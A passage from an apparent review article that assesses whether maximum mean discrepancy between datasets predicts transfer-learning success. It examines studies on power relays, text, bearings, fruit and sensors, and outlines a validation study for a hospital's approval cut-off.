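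This simulation favours the method because a combination does reproduce the target's average answers, namely a third of the first source's answer minus 3⅓. Over 1,000 repetitions, adding the corrected data generally gave better predictions than training on the target alone, and the improvement grew with the amount of source data. The method also beat three other transfer methods at every target sample size from 50 to 250. The noise in the target answers has a standard deviation of only half a unit, so two or three labelled target points would be enough to show that the first source's rule predicts 4 units too high, which no number of unlabelled points could show.

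## Whether measured discrepancy has tracked transfer in experiments

MMD could still be a useful guide if the shifts that break its guarantees are rare in practice. To find out, researchers train a model on one dataset, test it on another, repeat this for many pairs, and check whether the pairs with a larger MMD also have more errors. They usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The Pearson correlation measures how closely MMD and error follow a straight line, while the Spearman correlation compares only their rankings. If MMD tracked transfer well, both correlations would be strongly positive.

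### Eight relays on one power grid

A protection relay monitors the voltage and current at one point on a power grid and disconnects a line when it detects a fault. In *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fault detector trained on one relay's measurements works at another. They simulated a grid with eight relays around three buses, the junctions where lines meet. For each relay, they trained a small neural network to recognise faults anywhere on the grid from 50-millisecond recordings, then tested it at the other seven, giving 56 ordered pairs of source and target relays.

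The average F1 score was nearly the same at the network's own relay (0.730) as elsewhere (0.734), but false alarms rose from 9 to 34 per cent of the fault-free recordings, while missed faults fell from 40 to 32 per cent of the recordings with a fault. The researchers therefore compared MMD with each kind of error separately. They used the network's last hidden layer as the representation and computed the biased estimate of squared MMD between 150 fault-free recordings from the source relay and 150 from the target, then did the same for recordings with a fault.

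| Squared MMD between | Compared with | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-free recordings | False alarms | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Recordings with a fault | Missed faults | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The correlation with false alarms has the wrong sign, since relays farther from the source by this measure tended to have fewer of them. The correlation with missed faults has the right sign but almost disappears when computed on rankings, so a few unusual pairs probably account for most of it. If the 56 pairs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the Spearman correlation would be about −0.43 to 0.08 for false alarms and −0.22 to 0.30 for missed faults. Each relay appears in 14 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the real uncertainty is greater.

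This is a poor result for MMD, especially since the experiment compared the two classes separately, which requires target labels that a real user of MMD would not have.

However, the study is a weak test. Each source model has its own features and its own bandwidth, set to the median distance among its 300 source recordings, so the 56 MMD values lie on eight different scales. If more distant targets had more false alarms for every source, but the most cautious detectors happened to have the largest MMD values overall, the pooled correlation could be negative even though MMD ranked each source's targets correctly. Calculating a rank correlation across the seven targets of each source and averaging the eight results would have been better. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues note that the scales differ and present the correlations only as descriptive. They also calculated the correlations from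 a single training run per relay, although they had trained each network five times.

They suggest, but did not test, another explanation for the negative sign. A network that misclassifies most of the target's fault-free recordings as faults may give them all similar features, which could lower the MMD while the error is high.

The errors also depended on the direction of transfer. Detectors trained at the middle bus gave false alarms on 67 per cent of fault-free recordings at the other two buses, compared with 36 per cent in the opposite direction. MMD is the same in both directions when computed with one shared representation and bandwidth, so it could not have predicted this difference.

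### 130 pairs of text collections

The evidence from language processing is more favourable. In *Domain Divergences*, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) compared 12 distance measures on 130 source-target pairs. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding names, and deciding whether a review is positive. For each task, they trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on one collection of texts and measured how much its score dropped on each of the others. Four of the 12 measures were MMD with different kernels, computed on DistilBERT's features for 1,000 random sentences with a software package's default bandwidths and averaged over three draws.

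The table gives the correlation between the drop and seven of the measures. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each word occurs in the two collections. The proxy A-distance measures how well a classifier can tell the collections apart.

| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| MMD, Laplace kernel | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
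| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| MMD, energy kernel | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

All 12 correlations for MMD are positive, so a larger discrepancy tended to go with a larger drop, but the relationship is loose. A correlation of 0.5 means that MMD accounts for a quarter of the variation in the drop, and a correlation of 0.22 means about 5 per cent.

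The choice of kernel matters as much as it did for the graph generators. The Gaussian kernel was the best of the four for parts of speech and the worst for names, and without target labels nobody could have known which kernel to use. Counting words did about as well as the best MMD kernel on the first two tasks and better on reviews, and it requires neither a network nor a bandwidth. The differences between measures are uncertain, though. The review figures come from five collections, which form only 20 ordered pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, the confidence interval for the rational quadratic kernel would run from 0.24 to 0.83, which includes the word-counting result and every other MMD figure in the reviews column.

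Kashyap and colleagues also checked whether each collection formed a distinct domain. By most measures, a text was about as close to the texts in some other collection as to those in its own. A single MMD between two collections may therefore average over several kinds of text, some much easier for the model than others.

### Which drop to predict

Kashyap and colleagues measured the drop from the model's score on its own source. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, argue that this mixes the difficulty of the target with the loss from training on a different dataset. Suppose a model scores 90 on its source and 75 on a target, a source drop of 15 points. If a model trained on the target itself would score only 80 there, the target is harder, and the loss from using the other dataset is 5 points. They call this 5-point loss the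 target drop, and a positive target drop is negative transfer.

Calderon and colleagues tested 21 models on seven language tasks. They measured distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of MMD, but their results are relevant to any distance. For models trained on the source, the Spearman correlation between distance and the source drop was 0.43 in classifying reviews, and the correlation between distance and the target drop was 0.73. These correlations were 0.09 and 0.38 for writing titles, and 0.53 and 0.54 for judging opinions about particular features of a product. On the other four tasks, neither correlation exceeded 0.19.

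The target drop is easier to predict from a symmetric distance than the source drop is. The source drop equals the target drop plus the difference between the two datasets' own scores, here 90 − 80. That difference changes sign when source and target are swapped, while a symmetric distance stays the same, so the Pearson correlation between them is exactly zero over all ordered pairs from a set of datasets. The difference in difficulty therefore adds variation to the source drop that no symmetric distance can explain, which lowers the distance's correlation with the source drop.

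The correlations in the table above may therefore understate how well MMD tracks the loss caused by transfer. Tracking that loss doesn't help a hospital that wants to know how many mistakes the classifier will make, because that number also depends on how difficult its own patients are to diagnose. Calderon and colleagues found that a transferred model's score on a target depended much more on the score of a model trained on that target than on the transferred model's score on its source.

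### Bearings and fruit

Engineers often report a few MMD values next to a few accuracies and take them as confirmation that MMD tracks transfer. Davydov, Repechko and Nikonorov (2026), in *CGML++*, detected damaged bearings from vibrations, using a standard collection of recordings from a motor running at four loads, numbered 0 to 3. Four experiments used three of the loads as the source and the fourth as the target. A fifth used all the recordings at 12,000 readings per second as the source and recordings at 48,000 as the target. The model received one healthy and one damaged example from the target before the test. The table gives the MMD, computed with a Gaussian kernel and the median heuristic, and the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning and of the new method, CGML++. Accuracy is the average of the shares of healthy and damaged bearings classified correctly.

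| Target | MMD | Fine-tuning | CGML++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load 1 | 0.026 | 86.0% | 95.5% |
| Load 2 | 0.030 | 84.5% | 94.4% |
| Load 0 | 0.061 | 89.3% | 95.0% |
| Load 3 | 0.151 | 86.7% | 95.9% |
| 48,000 readings per second | 0.189 | 78.1% | 90.9% |

Davydov and colleagues conclude that MMD correlates with the loss of performance. Across the four loads, however, accuracy was if anything higher where MMD was larger. The Spearman correlation between MMD and accuracy is 0.6 for fine-tuning and 0.4 for CGML++, and it is also positive for the three other methods. Four targets are very little evidence for a correlation in either direction. Results for the same target varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 to 14 points, so the differences of one to five points between loads may be noise.

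MMD appears to track accuracy only because of the fifth target, in the last row. For fine-tuning, the Pearson correlation between MMD and accuracy is 0.26 across the four loads and −0.60 once the fifth target is added. That target was sampled at a higher rate, so a window of 1,024 readings covers a quarter as much time, and an engineer would expect transfer to be harder there without computing anything.

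They also write, citing earlier work, that an MMD above 0.15 typically indicates a difficult transfer. Load 3's MMD of 0.151 is just above that threshold. Yet fine-tuning did better on load 3 than on loads 1 and 2, whose MMDs were about a fifth as large, and CGML++ achieved its best result on load 3. Elsewhere in the paper they describe 0.151 as low and the shift as mild.

A study of fruit detection has even fewer data points. In *Lightweight pear detection in unstructured orchards via selective information propagation*, Cao, Kan and colleagues (2026) designed a pear detector and also evaluated it on mangoes and apples. They computed squared MMD on the detector's features for 500 images of each fruit and found 0.12 between pears and mangoes and 0.30 between pears and apples. The detector's average precision, a standard score for object detection, was 95.2 per cent on pears, 98.2 on mangoes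 and 77.9 on apples.

The more distant fruit had the lower score, but with only two targets, a measure unrelated to transfer would rank them correctly half the time. The apple images are also harder, with about 41 small, crowded fruits in each, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that MMD cannot separate the effect of distance from that of difficulty. It is also unclear whether these scores measure transfer, because they describe training on each dataset's own training images in one place and using the pears as the training source in another. If they trained on the apples, the score of 77.9 is not a transfer result and cannot show whether MMD predicts transfer.

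### Comparing settings and models

The best result for MMD comes from a narrower problem. *Cross-sensor domain adaptation multi-point monitoring network for mechanical fault diagnosis* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model from one vibration sensor on a machine to another that has no labels. Two weights in the training loss balance learning the source labels against matching the two sensors' features, and divide the matching between two terms. The best weights are normally found by checking accuracy on labelled target data, which the user does not have.

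Instead, for each pair of sensors, they trained the model with 25 combinations of weights and kept the combination with the smallest squared MMD between the model's output probabilities for the source and those for the target. They then used the hidden target labels to compare its accuracy with that of the best combination. There were six ordered pairs of sensors on a bearing rig and six on a gearbox. On the bearings, the chosen combination was as accurate as the best one for five pairs and 2.3 points less accurate for the sixth. On the gearbox, it was as accurate as the best one for three pairs and at most 3.6 points less accurate for the others.

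Those losses are far smaller than the average loss from picking the weights at random, because bad weights gave very low accuracy. Accuracy averaged over all 25 combinations was about 65 per cent on the bearings and 82 per cent on the gearbox, while the best combinations came close to 100 per cent.

This was easier than judging whether two datasets are similar enough. All 25 models for a pair saw the same data and output probabilities for the same five classes, so the MMD values were on nearly the same scale. Many combinations were almost perfect, so the rule only had to avoid the bad ones. Each class was also about equally common at every sensor, so the rule did not penalise a correct model for a difference in class proportions. It could still have failed to detect a model that swapped two equally common faults at the target. The researchers did not compare the smallest MMD values across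 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show which transfers to attempt.

Other researchers have used MMD to choose among pre-trained models. *Evaluating Transferability in Retrieval Tasks* (Dai, Raffiee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for search systems, which rank documents by relevance to a query. The score is the squared MMD between the features of relevant and irrelevant documents for each query, averaged over queries. A large value is good here, because it means the model already separates relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

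One study tested whether an MMD score ranked models in the order of their performance after fine-tuning. On seven datasets, the rank correlation, weighted towards the best models, ranged from 0.52 to 1.00 and was at least 0.80 on six of them. The score compares two groups of documents from the target data, so these results don't show whether the distance between source and target data predicts transfer. Computing the score also requires labels to identify the relevant documents, and each correlation is based on about six models.

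The result again depended on the kernel. On a collection of medical documents, the Gaussian kernel ranked the six models correctly apart from one tie. With a linear kernel, the two best models had the two lowest scores, and the Spearman correlation between score and final performance was −0.37. Dai and colleagues' procedure for choosing the kernel from the target labels before fine-tuning favoured the Gaussian kernel for these models, so the choice did not require knowing the results.

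They also tested the distance between datasets directly. The source was always ImageNet, and the targets were a handful of image collections, such as birds, cars and house numbers. They measured how much pre-training on ImageNet improved on training on the target from scratch, as a fraction of the greatest possible improvement. This is a good measure because it is negative exactly when pre-training hurts. They found a significant correlation between this gain and a distance that first averages the features of all the relevant images for each query. But a correlation from one source and a few targets can depend heavily on one or two of those targets, as it did for the bearings.

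### How the experiments differ

The experiments that compared datasets, together with the one on sensors, differ in ways that affect how much one can learn from them.

| Experiment | Pairs | Difference between source and target | Features | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power relays | 56, from 8 relays | Position on one grid | Each source model's own | None |
| Text collections | 130, from 21 collections | Topic and kind of writing | One pre-trained network | None |
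| Bearings | 5 | Motor load or sampling rate | Network trained on the source | 0.15, from earlier work |
| Fruit | 2 | Kind of fruit and orchard | The pear detector's | None |
| Sensors | 12, with 25 settings each | Position on one machine | The model's answers | None, smallest value wins |
| ImageNet to other images | One source, a handful of targets | Largely unrelated subjects | Pre-trained network | None |

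Counting dataset pairs overstates the evidence, because the same datasets appear in multiple pairs. In the relay study, one relay with unusual recordings would affect a quarter of the pairs. The number of separate datasets is a better measure, but it still overstates the evidence from the relays, because all eight recorded the same simulated events on one grid.

A wide mixture of shifts also tends to produce a higher correlation than a narrow one. A study that includes photographs of birds and of house numbers will show, as expected, that very different datasets transfer worse than similar ones. The hospital's question is harder because all its candidates are chest X-rays. The four motor loads, where MMD did not help, are closer to its situation than the collections that Dai and colleagues compared with ImageNet.

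Discrepancy measured on learned features does not clearly predict transfer better than discrepancy measured on raw ones. Word counts did at least as well as DistilBERT's features, and the features of a model trained on the source can change with the failure one wants to predict, as may have happened with the relays. A single pre-trained network has the advantage of putting every discrepancy value on the same scale.

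The largest set of dataset pairs comes from a study that did not use MMD. *Have I Solved This Before?* (Margraf, Cui and Hähner, 2026) collected 38 sets of industrial images that show defects in materials such as carbon fibre and metal. For each set, the study evolved a small image-processing program to find the defects and then ran it on the other 37, which gives 1,406 transfers. It measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random guessing. It compared the datasets by the cosine similarity of their average ResNet-50 features and by five simpler properties, such as texture and edge density.

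The Spearman correlation between similarity and success was at most 0.22, and all the measures together explained 4 to 5 per cent of the variation in success. These results don't show how well MMD would have predicted success, because the cosine similarity of two averages ignores the spread of the images. Among these studies, only the one by Margraf and colleagues defined a successful transfer by a threshold and used logistic regression to estimate the probability of success from the similarities. That is closer to the decision a user has to make than a correlation is.

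The threshold for success was only 0.05, barely above guessing, so a program counted as successful might still be useless in a factory. The significance tests also treat the 1,406 transfers as independent, although each dataset takes part in 74 of them.

### From a correlation to wrong approvals

A hospital that uses a cut-off needs to know how many of the transfers it approves will be harmful. The studies of relays, text, bearings and fruit do not report this. One can estimate it from a correlation by assuming, for example, that MMD and the rise in error are jointly normal, that 30 per cent of all transfers are harmful, and that the cut-off approves the half with the lowest MMD.

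| Correlation between MMD and the rise in error | Share of approved transfers that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 9% |

With a correlation of 0.2, about what the Gaussian kernel achieved for finding names, the cut-off is hardly better than approving transfers at random. With a correlation of 0.5, it halves the proportion of approved transfers that do harm, but one in six still does. That may be acceptable for choosing which classifier to test first, but not for using a classifier without testing it. The correlations from text are also optimistic if the best kernel is chosen for each task, because that choice depends on the results.

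Paul and colleagues found that roughly half of the aerial-image adaptations that met their cut-offs did harm, even though they had fitted those cut-offs to the same pairs of datasets.

### A study that would count them

A proper validation study would choose the cut-off on some datasets and count the wrong approvals on others. It would not suffer from the shortage of labels that makes MMD attractive, because it could use data that already have labels and hide them until the end. For the hospital's decision, the study could take one classifier and a large number of other hospitals and proceed as follows:

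1. Define a harmful transfer in advance, for example one in which accuracy is more than 5 points lower than at the first hospital. If the alternative is to train a new model, harm should instead mean negative transfer.
2. Fix the representation, the kernel, the bandwidth, the estimate and the number of images from each hospital. The number should be what a typical user would have, perhaps 300.
3. Divide the hospitals at random into a development group and a test group. Use the labels of the development group to choose the cut-off, and the kernel too if there are several candidates.
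4. Compute the MMD for each hospital in the test group, and approve or reject the transfer, before anyone looks at its labels.
5. Measure the classifier's accuracy at each test hospital on separate labelled images. About 1,500 images would give a margin of error of 2 points.
6. Report how many of the approved transfers were harmful, how many of the harmful ones the cut-off approved, and how many harmless ones it rejected.

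Using one classifier avoids the relay study's problem of eight scales, because every value comes from the same features and bandwidth, and each hospital enters the study only once. Testing whether a cut-off works for many classifiers also requires many source hospitals. Researchers should then keep every hospital that appears in a test pair out of the development group, and calculate confidence intervals by resampling hospitals, not pairs.

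The study would have to be large. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of approved transfers are harmful, it would need 59 approved test hospitals with no harmful transfers, or 93 with one. If the cut-off approves half of all hospitals, the test group would need at least 118. A smaller study could still show that a cut-off is bad. For instance, 5 harmful transfers among 20 approvals would rule out a harm rate as low as 5 per cent.

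The researchers should also compare the cut-off with simpler rules on the same hospitals. They could approve every classifier, which in the example above is wrong 30 per cent of the time. They could label 50 or 100 target images and approve the classifier if it gets enough of them right. Or they could compare only how often the classifier gives each answer at the two hospitals. If labelling 50 images led to far fewer wrong approvals than MMD, the cut-off would be worth using only where even 50 labels can't be obtained.

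A study should cover the kinds of shift that users will meet, in roughly their natural proportions, and report results for each kind separately. A cut-off might catch every change of scanner but miss every concept shift, so a study that included only new scanners would make it look safe. Artificial noise added to images is useful for checking the software, but it doesn't show how often harmful shifts with a small MMD occur in hospitals.

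A first test of an MMD cut-off would need no new data, because Margraf and colleagues have published their data and code. Someone could compute an MMD for each of the 1,406 transfers, choose a cut-off using 19 of the datasets, and test it on the 342 transfers among the other 19. The definition of success would have to be stricter than a Matthews coefficient of 0.05, but with a realistic definition, so few programs might transfer successfully that the best cut-off would approve almost nothing.
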